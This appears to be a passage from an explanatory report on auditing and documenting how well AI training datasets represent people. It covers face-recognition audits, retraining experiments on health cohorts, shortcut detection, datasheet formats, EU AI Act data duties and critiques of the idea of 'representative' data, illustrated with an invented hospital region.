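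Buolamwini and Gebru could not identify the cause, because the companies did not describe their training data. They suggest that skin colour may be only part of the explanation, and that the training data may have lacked certain facial shapes or ways of presenting as a woman. They also expected higher error rates on everyday pictures, because the portraits they used had steady light and showed people facing the camera. Like the programs, the test set had only two categories for sex, which annotators assigned based on names, titles and appearance.

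Bergman and colleagues report that a later paper by Raji and Buolamwini found smaller gaps between groups in the systems of companies that Gender Shades had named. Publishing the gaps seems to have led the companies to reduce them, which is a strong practical argument for this kind of audit. However, PPB was available to download, so a company could improve on its faces without improving as much on others.

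### FHIBE, a test set built with consent

Makers of face datasets have since drawn sharp criticism for taking pictures from the web without asking the people in them. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 image datasets that researchers had used to test for bias. Owners had withdrawn seven, and only four of the 27 mentioned consent. When people had not described themselves, researchers often guessed their race and sex from the pictures.

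The team at Sony AI built a replacement called the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants sent in pictures of themselves, agreed in writing to their use, and reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw later and keep the money, and Sony AI has promised to replace their images with similar ones as far as possible. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders and number plates, and checked every picture by hand.

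FHIBE comes much closer than PPB to covering a domain as well as a set of groups. Its pictures come from 785 camera models and show people indoors and outdoors, in varied light and weather, and in 16 body poses. Annotators marked the outlines of bodies and faces and the positions of features such as eyes and feet. An auditor can use it to test programs that find people in a scene, trace their outlines or identify their poses, and can check whether a gap in accuracy between groups persists when the groups appear in similar light or at a similar distance. Earlier datasets collected with consent mostly show heads and shoulders facing the camera, so they can't be used for many of these tasks.

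Sony AI's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (2025) describes the collection as demographically balanced. People in Africa supplied 44.7% of the images, compared with about 3% in COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs. But Europe supplied 4.4%, and countries the World Bank classes as low-income supplied 0.3%, or roughly 30 images. A developer would learn almost nothing from FHIBE about how a program works in low-income countries.

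Xiang and colleagues used the dataset to test existing models on eight specialised tasks, including finding faces and checking whether two pictures show the same person. They also asked general-purpose models questions about the images. They confirmed biases found in earlier research and also found that models performed worse on older people, which they say nobody had documented before. The general-purpose models made strongly stereotyped associations with people's pronouns and ancestry.

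The finding about age probably understates the problem for the very old, because FHIBE includes nobody over 75. It also includes no children. Combining age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin type gives 1,234 intersectional groups, but half of them have nine images or fewer, too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

### Testing training data by retraining

A good test set can reveal a gap without revealing whether the training data caused it. To find that out, an auditor can train the same kind of model many times on different mixes of people and see whether the gap changes. Vethman and colleagues turned this idea into two plots. The first, the *representation association plot*, varies a group's share of the training data and holds everything else constant. For women and men, the procedure is:

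1. Discard records at random from the larger group until both groups have the same number of sick people and the same number of healthy people.
2. Divide the remaining records into three parts, train on two and test on the third, then rotate so that each part serves once as the test.
3. From the training parts, draw a series of training sets of equal size in which women make up 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 100%. Keep the number of sick people the same in every set.
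4. Test each resulting model on women alone, on men alone, and on a mix that matches the original dataset.

The team repeats the procedure 20 times, keeping different records in the first step each time, and uses the variation between runs to show how uncertain the results are. Every training set has the same size and the same proportion of sick people, so a change in performance must come from the mix of groups or from chance.

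The plot shows performance against the group's share of the training data, with one line per group. If both lines are flat and overlap, the audit has found no problem. If they are flat but apart, the model serves one group better whatever the mix, so collecting more people from the other group is unlikely to help. If a line slopes, the group's share matters, and the plot shows roughly where increasing it further stops helping.

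Fixing the size of the training set can mean leaving out most of the data. In the hospital region, a comparison of C with everyone else could use only 400 of the 10,000 records, 200 from each side. A training set drawn only from C would have about 133 records, so every other training set would have to be equally small. The results would come from a much weaker model than the one the hospital is building.

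The second plot, the *representation expansion plot*, removes this restriction. The auditor trains a model on every combination of, for example, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the available women and the same percentages of the men, which makes 25 training sets of different sizes. Each group keeps its natural rate of illness, as it would if the hospital collected more records. The results form two surfaces, one for each group, whose height shows the performance for that group.

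Adding data from men may improve the model for women, in which case any additional records are useful. It may make no difference, in which case only more records from women are worth collecting to improve the model for them. Or it may make the model worse for women, in which case separate models may be better. A separate body of theory addresses how quickly extra records improve a model and whether a group's share of the data matters more than its number of records.

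### What retraining showed on the Lifelines cohort

Vethman and colleagues tried both plots on Lifelines, a study that follows the health of 167,729 people in the north of the Netherlands. They trained models to predict, from information participants gave at the start, who would develop type 2 diabetes or cardiovascular disease by the first follow-up, five to eight years later. Both outcomes were rare, as 1.02% of participants developed diabetes and 2.36% developed cardiovascular disease.

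They used two common kinds of model. Logistic regression gives each variable a fixed weight and adds up the evidence. XGBoost builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The table gives the AUC results of the first plot for XGBoost. Logistic regression gave similar results.

| Groups compared | Cardiovascular disease | Type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
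| Under 50 and over 50 | Performance depends on the mix | Slightly better for the young (0.96 against 0.94), whatever the mix |
| Women and men | A gap, whatever the mix | No gap |
| With and without a university or college education | A smaller gap, whatever the mix | Better for the more educated, whatever the mix |

Predictions of cardiovascular disease for people over 50 improved as their share of the training data rose from zero to about half, then levelled off. Predictions for younger people stayed steady until the share of people over 50 passed about 60%, then got worse. Vethman and colleagues conclude that a training set in which 50% to 60% of people are over 50 would serve both groups well, a range they could not have found from census proportions.

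For sex and education, changing the mix closed none of the gaps, at least at the training set sizes the team tried. The data may still be inadequate for women or for people with less education. The questionnaires might include too few questions about the symptoms or living conditions that matter most in one group, and more records with the same omissions would not narrow the gap. Vethman and colleagues also warn against treating a clean result as proof that no problem exists, since another measure might reveal one.

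In the second plot, the most useful records to add differed by disease. For diabetes, adding records from either age group improved predictions for both. For cardiovascular disease, XGBoost needed records from the age group it was predicting for and gained little from the other group's records.

Vethman and colleagues left ethnicity out because the Lifelines dataset had too few migrants from non-Western countries for the method to work. These migrants made up only 1.3% of participants, about 2,200 people, compared with 3.2% in the region, nearly 15% in the Netherlands and over 25% in its larger cities. If they developed diabetes at the same rate as everyone else, there would be about 22 cases among them, far too few to divide into three parts and compare across many training mixes, so the count of participants is the only evidence available about the group that the dataset most clearly underrepresented.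 Vethman and colleagues suggest working with studies in more diverse parts of the country.

### Looking for shortcuts before building the model

Some models fail because of the features they use to make predictions. For example, one hospital may treat more serious cases and also print its own mark on every X-ray. A model can then learn to rely on the mark instead of the lungs, which researchers call a shortcut. The model may score very well at that hospital and badly elsewhere, and a test will not reveal the shortcut if the test data have the same association.

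Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe a way to look for shortcuts before anyone trains the model that doctors will use. Their method, G-AUDIT, comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It checks every recorded attribute of the data, such as a patient's age or the year of a scan, in two ways.

One is whether the attribute would help to guess the answer. The team calls this *utility* and measures it by mutual information:

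utility = H(label) − H(label, given the attribute)

H is Shannon's diversity index, applied here to the labels to measure how uncertain they are. Utility is therefore how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label. The team then adjusts this figure for chance and for the number of categories.

The other question is whether a model could infer the attribute from the data it receives, which the team calls *detectability*. For example, a model given only a photograph might still infer the patient's age. To measure detectability, the researchers train a separate model to predict the attribute from the image and test it on images that weren't used in training. Where the disease affects the image, they train one such model on sick patients and another on healthy ones. Otherwise a model could appear to detect the attribute when it was really detecting the disease.

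An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public set of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, each labeled as malignant or not.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
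| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most suspicious attributes do not describe the patient. Image size and year probably reflect the type of camera or the clinic, and a model could infer them even after the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions. An auditor who checked only age, sex and skin colour would have missed the three largest risks.

The utility scores look tiny, so the team ran an experiment to interpret them. They added an artificial mark to the images that a model could always detect, and they controlled how closely the mark matched the diagnosis. They trained a model on these images, then tested it on others in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility score was similar to those of year and image size, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is roughly the worst case, because real attributes are harder to detect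 and their relationship to the diagnosis seldom reverses completely.

A model that uses a neutral attribute as a shortcut can still harm a group. The team also audited notes in which doctors might have described patients in stigmatising language. In two of three tasks, the doctor's specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could easily treat women and Black patients differently from others.

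G-AUDIT is a poor tool for detecting which groups are missing from a dataset. Skin colour has a utility of zero in the table because it is unrelated to the diagnosis in these data, and a dataset with hardly any dark-skinned patients could give the same score. In the hospital region, 60% of C's patients are sick, compared with 20% of the other patients, yet knowing a patient's group removes only about 1.5% of the uncertainty about the diagnosis because C is so small. The method can examine only recorded attributes, and someone with medical knowledge still has to decide whether a suspicious attribute is a flaw or a real sign of disease.

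### Results for one dataset, one model and one measure

Testing models evaluates a combination of a dataset, a kind of model and a measure of performance, and changing any of them can change the verdict. Including Lifelines records of people under 50 in the training data made almost no difference to XGBoost's predictions of cardiovascular disease in older people, but it made logistic regression's predictions worse. Vethman and colleagues strongly advise anyone using logistic regression to train a separate model for people over 50. Whether Lifelines has too many young people therefore depends on the model.

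The choice of measure can matter just as much. Suppose the hospital's model gave everybody in C a score 0.2 higher than it would give a similar person in A. With one threshold for the whole region, far more healthy people in C would receive a false alarm. An audit that relied on AUC alone would miss this, because C's AUC would not change. Within C, the sick would still rank above the healthy as often as before.

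Testing also has to be repeated for each new model. Drenkow and colleagues offer G-AUDIT partly to avoid this, since an auditor needs to run it only once for each dataset and task. But when they audited intensive-care records, detectability varied with the kind of model used to measure it, and they suggest using several.

The computation needed for retraining rises steeply with the size of the model. With 21 mixes, three rotations and 20 repetitions, Vethman and colleagues' first plot requires 1,260 training runs for a single pair of groups. That is feasible for a regression on health records but not for a large language model. The makers of a public dataset also cannot run these tests for every purpose that later users may find for it.

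## The view that a dataset's making must be documented

A dataset's makers can document how they made it, even if no one tests it. Advocates of documentation argue that without this record, people are likely to misread the counts and the test results.

For example, developers trained software that guided the allocation of healthcare to predict the cost of each patient's care, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Health services had spent too little on Black patients, so the software underestimated how ill they were. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) traces the bias to this choice of label. More records from Black patients would not have fixed it. An auditor who compared the predictions with the recorded costs might even have found them equally accurate for every group, because the mistake was using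 cost to measure need.

Measurements can mislead in a similar way. Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, read too high on people with darker skin. An auditor who sees these readings in a table of patient data has no reason to doubt them without knowing which device produced them.

A dataset's makers also know whom they removed. Some health datasets contain only men and women because their makers deleted every patient whose recorded gender was neither, and users cannot discover this by counting the remaining records. Alderman and colleagues conclude that users can detect some of a dataset's limitations, but only its makers can know about others.

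### Datasheets

Electronic components come with a sheet that lists their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, propose the same for datasets. Their datasheet is a set of questions in seven parts: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. Several of the questions bear directly on inclusivity:

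- If the dataset is a sample, what is the larger set, is the sample representative of it, and how did the makers check?
- Which subpopulations does the dataset identify, such as age groups or genders, how did the makers identify them, and how are the records distributed among them?
- Did people report their own attributes, or did somebody infer them, for example by guessing ages with a model?
- Who collected the data, and what were they paid?
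- Could anything about the composition or collection lead to unfair treatment of a group in some future use?
- For which tasks should nobody use the dataset?

Other questions deal with consent and privacy.

Gebru and colleagues want dataset makers to read every question on the datasheet before they collect any data. A hospital team that knows it will have to explain how it checked representativeness, for example, may add a second clinic to its plan while that is still easy. Gebru and colleagues oppose generating datasheets automatically because software could fill in the counts without the makers having to think about the questions.

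Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about a year, partly by helping product teams at two large American technology companies write datasheets. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the final version spreads them across the other sections. On lawyers' advice, the researchers also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

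Dataset makers who scrape pictures or posts from the web usually have no way to ask the people in them about their age or ethnicity. Gebru and colleagues suggest giving figures for the whole population where they exist. For example, the widely used collection of emails from the energy company Enron doesn't include each author's demographic details, but figures for Enron's workforce are available.

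### Data statements

Both language and people's interpretation of it vary with place, age and social class. In 2018 Bender and Friedman, in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, proposed a format for documenting both kinds of variation in text and speech datasets. The makers explain why they chose the texts and name the language variety precisely, for example "English as spoken in Palo Alto, California". They describe the speakers, a term that includes writers, by age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and any speech disorder. They describe the annotators, who labelled or transcribed the material, in much the same way. The statement also covers the time, place and audience of the speech, the genre and topic, the recording quality, and the data statements of any older datasets that the makers reused.

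One worked example of a data statement covers a collection of labels for about 19,000 tweets, which researchers built to train hate-speech detectors. The statement shows that the sample is narrow despite its size. The researchers searched Twitter for contentious terms, some of which they had gathered from feminist Facebook groups. About 23% of the tweets were reactions to an Australian cooking show, and the racist tweets were mostly about Islam. A developer could infer that a detector trained on the collection has had little chance to learn about racism against anyone but Muslims.

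The description of the annotators is just as useful. Besides 1,065 crowdworkers, the researchers recruited 16 experts for their understanding of feminism and racism. Thirteen were women, eleven were white Europeans, and most were native speakers of Danish. None had English as their only native language. The experts may have judged the tweets well, but a user who disagrees with the labels can see whose judgement they reflect. The researchers could offer only impressions of the people who wrote the tweets, such as that most were probably white, and they acknowledge that uncertainty in the data statement.

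Bender and Friedman also imagine a case where a missing description does harm. An American university hospital builds a system that detects disease outbreaks from tweets, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The system includes another supplier's program for recognising English, which its developers trained on edited British and American text. The program classifies many Nigerian tweets as "not English" and discards them, so doctors in Abuja order needless tests. If the supplier had published a data statement, the Abuja staff could have spotted the mismatch before installing the system.

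Bender and Friedman ask for a long data statement with each new dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words in every paper that uses it. Two earlier surveys of conference papers on language technology had found that between 33% and 81% didn't name the language they studied, which always seemed to be English. A second version of the format appeared in 2021, and Tech Policy Lab (2024), a group at the University of Washington, has since published a third guide to writing data statements.

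### Data cards, nutrition labels and Croissant

Long documents discourage readers who only want to know whether a dataset suits them. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes the *data card*, a format developed with 12 teams at Google that puts short answers before details. Its template covers 31 themes, including who is represented in the data, the criteria for including or excluding records, and any fairness analyses the makers have done.

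Each theme has questions at three depths. For sensitive attributes, the makers first tick those the dataset contains, such as race, religion or disability. Next they state whether they collected each attribute on purpose or whether somebody could infer it from the data. Finally they explain why the attribute is there and how it might affect the dataset's use. Pushkarna and colleagues found the tick boxes easiest to fill in but of little use to readers. The explanations helped readers judge risks but were hardest to write, because people had to put into words what they had never written down.

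One team used a data card to describe 30,000 images in which annotators had marked 100,000 people and recorded how old each appeared to be. Nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". Reviewers couldn't tell from the number whether that was acceptable and asked what rule the annotators had followed. The rate turned out to be fairly typical of similar datasets. The reason for the "unknown" labels matters for inclusivity because if annotators chose them more often for people in poor light, for example, an audit by age would leave out a disproportionate number of those people.

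The *dataset nutrition label*, first proposed in 2018, is modeled on the panel on packaged food and gives a summary readers can take in at a glance. Siddik and Pandit (2024), in *Datasheets for Healthcare AI*, judge that it covers purpose and usage restrictions well but demographics only in part. It can help readers identify biases, but in their view it has no place to record measures against them.

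In 2024 MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, released *Croissant*, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. A dataset's maker publishes a file in this format so that programs can find and load the data without custom code. An extension for responsible AI adds fields for the collection process, annotator demographics, known biases and recommended uses. An auditor could search thousands of these files for datasets whose makers described the annotators, which would be impractical with documents in different layouts. The software can't check the descriptions, though, and it accepts vague entries such as "some bias possible".

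| Format | Form | Main information about people | Main gap for an inclusivity audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers to open questions, for any kind of data | Subpopulations and their distribution, sampling, source of attributes, uses to avoid | Who the annotators were, beyond their role and pay |
| Data statement | Nine headings, with a short summary, for text and speech | Language variety, and demographics of speakers and annotators | Uses to avoid |
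| Data card | Blocks that run from overview to detail | Sensitive attributes, reasons for including them, fairness analyses | Teams can delete blocks, so cards may not be comparable |
| Nutrition label | Brief summary | Some demographics, usage restrictions | Measures against bias |
| Croissant | Structured file for software | Annotator demographics and known biases, in the extension | No standard count for each group |

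The formats work well together. A maker could write a datasheet, add the speaker and annotator headings from a data statement, and publish the main answers in Croissant.

### Questions for speech and health data

General questions can miss what matters most in a particular field. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke and colleagues, 2023) reviews 220 speech datasets and 178 studies, then adds questions for makers of speech data. Fewer than 10% of the datasets were balanced by gender and age, and only about 3% included non-binary speakers.

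The makers report the number of speakers, words and hours of speech for each group, because a hundred hours from one person show little about how a dialect varies. They define each accent, dialect or speech impairment instead of assuming that everyone uses the same categories. They also state whether people read aloud or spoke freely, since most people speak more formally when they read, and whether speakers switched between languages, a common cause of speech recognition errors.

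Poorer neighbourhoods tend to be noisier, so a maker who discards noisy speech recordings to improve quality may remove poorer speakers. A user would not know this unless the maker described the cleaning. Transcripts raise a similar problem. Many makers save money by using an existing speech recogniser to write them, and any errors it makes with an accent then become part of the new dataset's "correct" answers.

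Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues don't want every speech dataset to have equal numbers of speakers from each group. Such a rule would penalise researchers who record rare languages, for whom each additional speaker takes a lot of work.

For health data, an international project called STANDING Together produced the most widely discussed set of questions. According to Alderman and colleagues, the project involved more than 350 people from 58 countries, including patients, doctors, regulators and developers. Participants voted on draft items in several rounds and commented between rounds, and 26 people settled the final wording at a meeting in Birmingham. The final version has 18 recommendations for documenting datasets and 11 for using them.

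The documentation recommendations go further than datasheets in covering what is missing from a dataset. Makers should name any absent group that readers would expect to find, and explain its absence. They should give the proportion of people recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and state whether missing values are more common in some groups. They should also describe how the collection may have excluded people, for example through questionnaires in only one language, and say who decided on the labels. Where publishing an attribute could endanger people, as publishing sexual orientation can in some countries, makers should give totals instead of individual values.

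In their recommendations for users, Alderman and colleagues connect documentation with testing. They ask developers to identify in advance the groups that might be at risk, report how well the system works for each, and state how the dataset's purpose differs from their own. They don't expect any dataset to meet every item, and they want readers to treat an admitted limitation as a strength.

Siddik and Pandit based their Healthcare AI Datasheet on ordinary datasheets, expanding 18 fields to 55. The dataset's maker enters age ranges, gender and ethnicity, estimates how likely the distribution of each is to cause bias, and suggests remedies. In this format, an unknown gender distribution is itself a risk. Siddik and Pandit's comparison of formats lists ordinary datasheets as having no demographic information, which is too harsh, since Gebru and colleagues ask for the distribution of every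 subpopulation. The new format improves on datasheets by making the maker judge what the distribution might lead to. Siddik and Pandit could not find a public dataset with enough documentation to try their format on, so they tried it on invented ones.

### A model entry for the hospital

The invented hospital region shows how such an entry might look. The details below combine questions from datasheets, data statements and STANDING Together.

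| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To train and test a model that predicts an illness in the region's patients. The hospital's data team made the dataset, and the regional health authority paid for it. |
| Source | Adults who visited the city hospital between 2021 and 2024. The rural clinics keep paper records, so the team left them out. |
| Selection | The team began with 10,900 patients and removed 900 whose blood tests were incomplete: 500 from group A, 200 from B and 200 from C. |
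| Groups | A 8,000, B 1,800, C 200. The 2021 census gives 60%, 30% and 10%. Patients chose their group on a form printed only in A's main language. Staff filled it in for 1,500 people who had left it blank. |
| Label | "Sick" means that a hospital doctor diagnosed the illness within a year of the visit. Everyone else counts as healthy, including people whom nobody tested. The label is "sick" for 20% of A and B and 60% of C. |
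| Known gaps | No children. Few patients from C with mild illness, because most arrive as emergencies. |
| Uses to avoid | Screening people who feel well, care in the rural clinics, and any use with children. |

A reader can see from the *purpose* that the makers meant the model for the whole region, which is the standard for judging the rest of the entry. The purpose is not evidence that the data meet that standard.

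The *source* shows that people who use only the rural clinics are missing, whichever group they belong to. No table of groups would show this. The reader can infer that the data don't support use in those clinics, but can't tell whether rural patients differ enough from city patients for a model to fail on them.

The *selection* field shows that C's count is small partly because the hospital removed half of its 400 patients from C, compared with 6% of A's and 10% of B's. The team could double C's records without recruiting anyone if it found a way to use incomplete blood tests. The reader can't tell whether the 200 patients the hospital removed were healthier or sicker than those it kept.

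According to the *groups* entry, staff may have guessed up to 1,500 of the group labels, probably most often for people who couldn't read the form. Even a few mistakes could matter for the smallest group. If staff wrongly assigned 50 people to C, a quarter of C's records would describe people who don't belong to it. The entry doesn't include the number of mistakes.

The *label* is a warning about test results as well as training. If doctors test C's patients less often, some who are sick will appear in the data as healthy. A model that misses them will be scored as correct, so its measured false negative rate for C will be too low. A reader of the label knows to look for this problem but can't tell from it how large the problem is.

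The *known gaps* field links C's high illness rate to late arrival at the hospital, which the counts alone could not show. The last field rules out three uses in advance, although new evidence about rural patients might justify reconsidering the model's use there.

No field contains the error rate for any group, and a reader can't work one out from the fields together. The model in the earlier example missed half of C's sick patients. A different model trained on the same records might miss only a fifth, and the entry would be identical for both. A maker can add test results to the documentation, and data cards have a place for past performance, but these results hold only for the model and test data that produced them.

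A reader also has to trust whoever wrote the datasheet. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet does not prove a dataset's composition. An auditor with access to the hospital's records could count the 200 people from C again, but not the 200 whom the team had removed. Documentation can also be wrong by accident. Pushkarna and colleagues saw teams copy finished cards from similar datasets, including answers that were wrong for the new one. How often makers complete these forms, and whether the forms improve decisions, are separate questions that need their own evidence.

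### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require *providers*, usually the companies that develop the systems, to do much of this record-keeping for *high-risk* AI systems, which include recruitment software and many medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the Act with the changes marked.

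Article 10 requires providers to manage their training, validation and testing data in a way that suits the system's intended purpose. They have to deal with questions very like those in a datasheet:

- where the data came from and, for personal data, why somebody first collected them
- how people labelled, cleaned and combined the data
- what the provider assumes that the data measure and represent
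- whether suitable data are available in sufficient quantity
- which gaps or shortcomings prevent compliance, and how to address them

Providers must also examine the data for biases that are likely to affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. A provider would have to state assumptions such as the hospital's decision to count untested patients as healthy.

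Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative" but sets no minimum share for any group and specifies no reference distribution, so a provider has to argue that the data suffice for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical and behavioural setting in which people will use the system, as far as the purpose requires. A provider can meet the standard with several datasets combined, so the hospital could keep its skewed records and add a second collection with many more patients from C.

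Checking for bias can require sensitive information, such as ethnicity, whose use European privacy law restricts. As first adopted, Article 10 of the EU AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias when this was strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Providers had to limit access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once they had corrected the bias. The amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also extended the legal basis for some of this processing.

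Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance before the system goes on sale, and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the required contents, including, where relevant, datasheets that describe the training data, their origin and main characteristics, and how they were selected, labelled and cleaned. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form.

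This documentation is for the authorities and the independent bodies that assess some products before sale, so a patient or an outside researcher may never see it. A hospital that buys a system receives instructions for use under Article 13. These must include the system's performance for specific groups and relevant information about the datasets, but in both cases only "when appropriate". The Act asks for test evidence and a record of how the data was made, but leaves the provider some room to decide how much of either the buyer sees.

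None of these duties had taken effect by December 2026. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them just over a week beforehand. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The hospital's model predicts illness, so it would probably fall under the rules for medical devices and have until August 2028.

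## The view that counting people is not including them

Critics who hold the fourth view argue that people are included when they have a say in the categories that describe them, whether they take part, and what others do with the results. A table of each group's share of the data does not record any of this. A company could meet every documentation duty in the AI Act, match each group's share of the population and close its performance gaps without asking the people in its data what they wanted. The critics also think that calling a dataset "representative" encourages people to expect more from a count than it can provide.

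### What "representative" has meant

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the word's history. In 1895 the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed to the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen part of a population could stand for the whole. Some thought the idea dangerous, and one critic objected that "one cannot replace by calculation the real observation of facts".

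Kiaer tried two ways of choosing people. One followed an arbitrary rule, such as the first letter of a surname, so that nobody's preferences could affect the choice. The other used census figures to match the country's industries and regions, and relied on interviewers to visit rich, middle-income and poor households. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman helped to establish random selection as the better approach, and applied "representative" to the method instead of the sample. A representative method could produce a lopsided sample, as long as statisticians knew each person's chance of selection and could correct for it. By this standard, the hospital could pick patients from group C at five times the rate of everyone else. Its existing records would not meet the standard, because people who use only the rural clinics had no chance of selection.

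In politics, "representative" has meant standing for others since the 17th century. Someone can stand for people by resembling them, by having their authority and answering to them, as an elected politician does, or by having expertise that they lack. The people in a dataset did not choose it and cannot vote it out, so it can represent them only by resemblance. Much of the view that counting people is not including them follows from this.

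According to one account quoted by Chasalow and Levy, "representativity had replaced participation" in American crop statistics. In 1862 the magazine *American Agriculturist* asked readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to estimate the local harvest. The new Department of Agriculture adopted the method and built long relationships with its volunteers, whom it valued for knowing more than their neighbours. In the 1920s the estimates proved unreliable, partly because neighbours misled the volunteers, so the department asked farmers to report only on their own farms. It then mattered whether those farmers were typical, and the department eventually turned to random sampling. Officials got data for planning government programmes, but the farmers lost their relationship with the people collecting it.

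Researchers can also exclude people when they decide whom a sample should resemble. For *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, Helen and Robert Lynd wanted a city as representative as possible of American life, but also one with few black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They left Muncie's black residents out of their results. When they tabulated whether schoolchildren thought the white race was the best on earth, they excluded the black children's answers. Newspapers still presented the book as a portrait of the nation.

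Machine-learning researchers inherited several meanings of "representative", including the two that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard contrasted, miniature and coverage. Some algorithms select a "representative" subset that keeps the useful variety of a larger dataset, even if the larger dataset resembles no population. "Representation bias" can mean that a group has less than its share of the data, or that it has exactly its share and the model still works worse for it. Chasalow and Levy conclude that "representative" is rarely clear on its own, and that writers should specify of whom and in what way.

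### IBM's Diversity in Faces

IBM's program had the highest error rate on darker-skinned women of the three that Gender Shades tested. The next year, IBM researchers released a dataset meant to help developers build fairer face recognition. Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity in Faces*, describe how they annotated about 970,000 photographs of faces. They thought that age, sex and skin colour were too few attributes to capture how faces differ, so they used ten sets of measurements:

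- distances between facial features, the dimensions of the face, and the ratios between them (three sets)
- symmetry
- contrast around the lips, eyes and eyebrows
- skin colour
- age, as a model predicted it
- sex, as a model predicted it
- age and sex, as three human annotators judged them
- pose and image resolution

On the normalised Shannon index, the annotators' labels for sex scored 1.00, skin colour 0.91 and the annotators' estimates of age 0.86. Facial distances scored about 0.99, but this figure is hard to interpret. Researchers have to divide a continuous measurement into bins before they can apply the index, and six bins with equal numbers of faces would produce a score of 1 however similar the faces were. Merler and colleagues acknowledged that Flickr's users are not a cross-section of the public, and that the model that predicted age and sex was probably unfair because its developers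 had trained it on a narrow set of faces.

The photographs came from a public collection of 100 million images on the photo-sharing site Flickr. For each one, the team checked that the link still worked and that the photograph had a Creative Commons licence, which allows reuse on certain conditions. They then used software to find faces and discarded any that were blurred, too small or turned away from the camera. They did not ask the photographers or the people in the pictures for permission. The photographer's licence covers copyright, but it does not mean that the person in the photograph consented.

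NBC News reported on IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset in March 2019. Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019) reported that many photographers had never imagined their pictures being used this way. In *IBM Diversity in Faces*, Harvey (2021) found "party", "family" and "wedding" among the ten most common tags in a sample of the photographs. Harvey adds that many of the licences required users to credit the photographer, and that IBM had not done so.

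IBM replied that it had created the dataset for research, had limited access to verified researchers and would remove any image on request. But people had to email IBM a link to each photograph they wanted removed. Price (2019), in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software*, notes that IBM had not published the usernames of the Flickr accounts it drew on, so most people could not tell whether they were in the dataset. Robitzki, in *Finders Keepers*, cites an NBC report that a photographer with more than 1,000 pictures in the dataset got IBM to delete four.

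In 2020 Illinois residents sued IBM, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and FaceFirst, a face-recognition company, under a state law that requires consent for collecting biometric data. That year a judge let most of the claims against IBM proceed, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* reports that the parties agreed to drop the cases against IBM and FaceFirst. Microsoft and Amazon won, mainly because the relevant events had not taken place primarily in Illinois. The courts also found that neither company had used the dataset to improve its own technology. Google later settled on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. No court therefore made a final ruling on whether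 IBM had broken the law by measuring the faces.

### Categories that do not fit

Auditors have to sort people into categories before counting them, and critics argue that the categories can misdescribe people. Merler and colleagues warned that oversimplified gender categories could lead to technology that does not work fairly for everyone, but they then had annotators label every face as male or female. Any non-binary people in the dataset were therefore counted as male or female in its perfect score for balance between the sexes.

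Racial categories vary by country and can also hide differences that affect a model's performance. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that Black people in the United States may differ in their features from Black people in East Africa. It adds that nobody knows whether face recognition works equally well for Vietnamese and Korean people.

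Disability raises the same difficulty. An audit that counts "disabled people", or even "amputees", could still group someone who has lost a hand with someone who has lost a leg at the thigh. An image generator might portray one accurately and the other badly.

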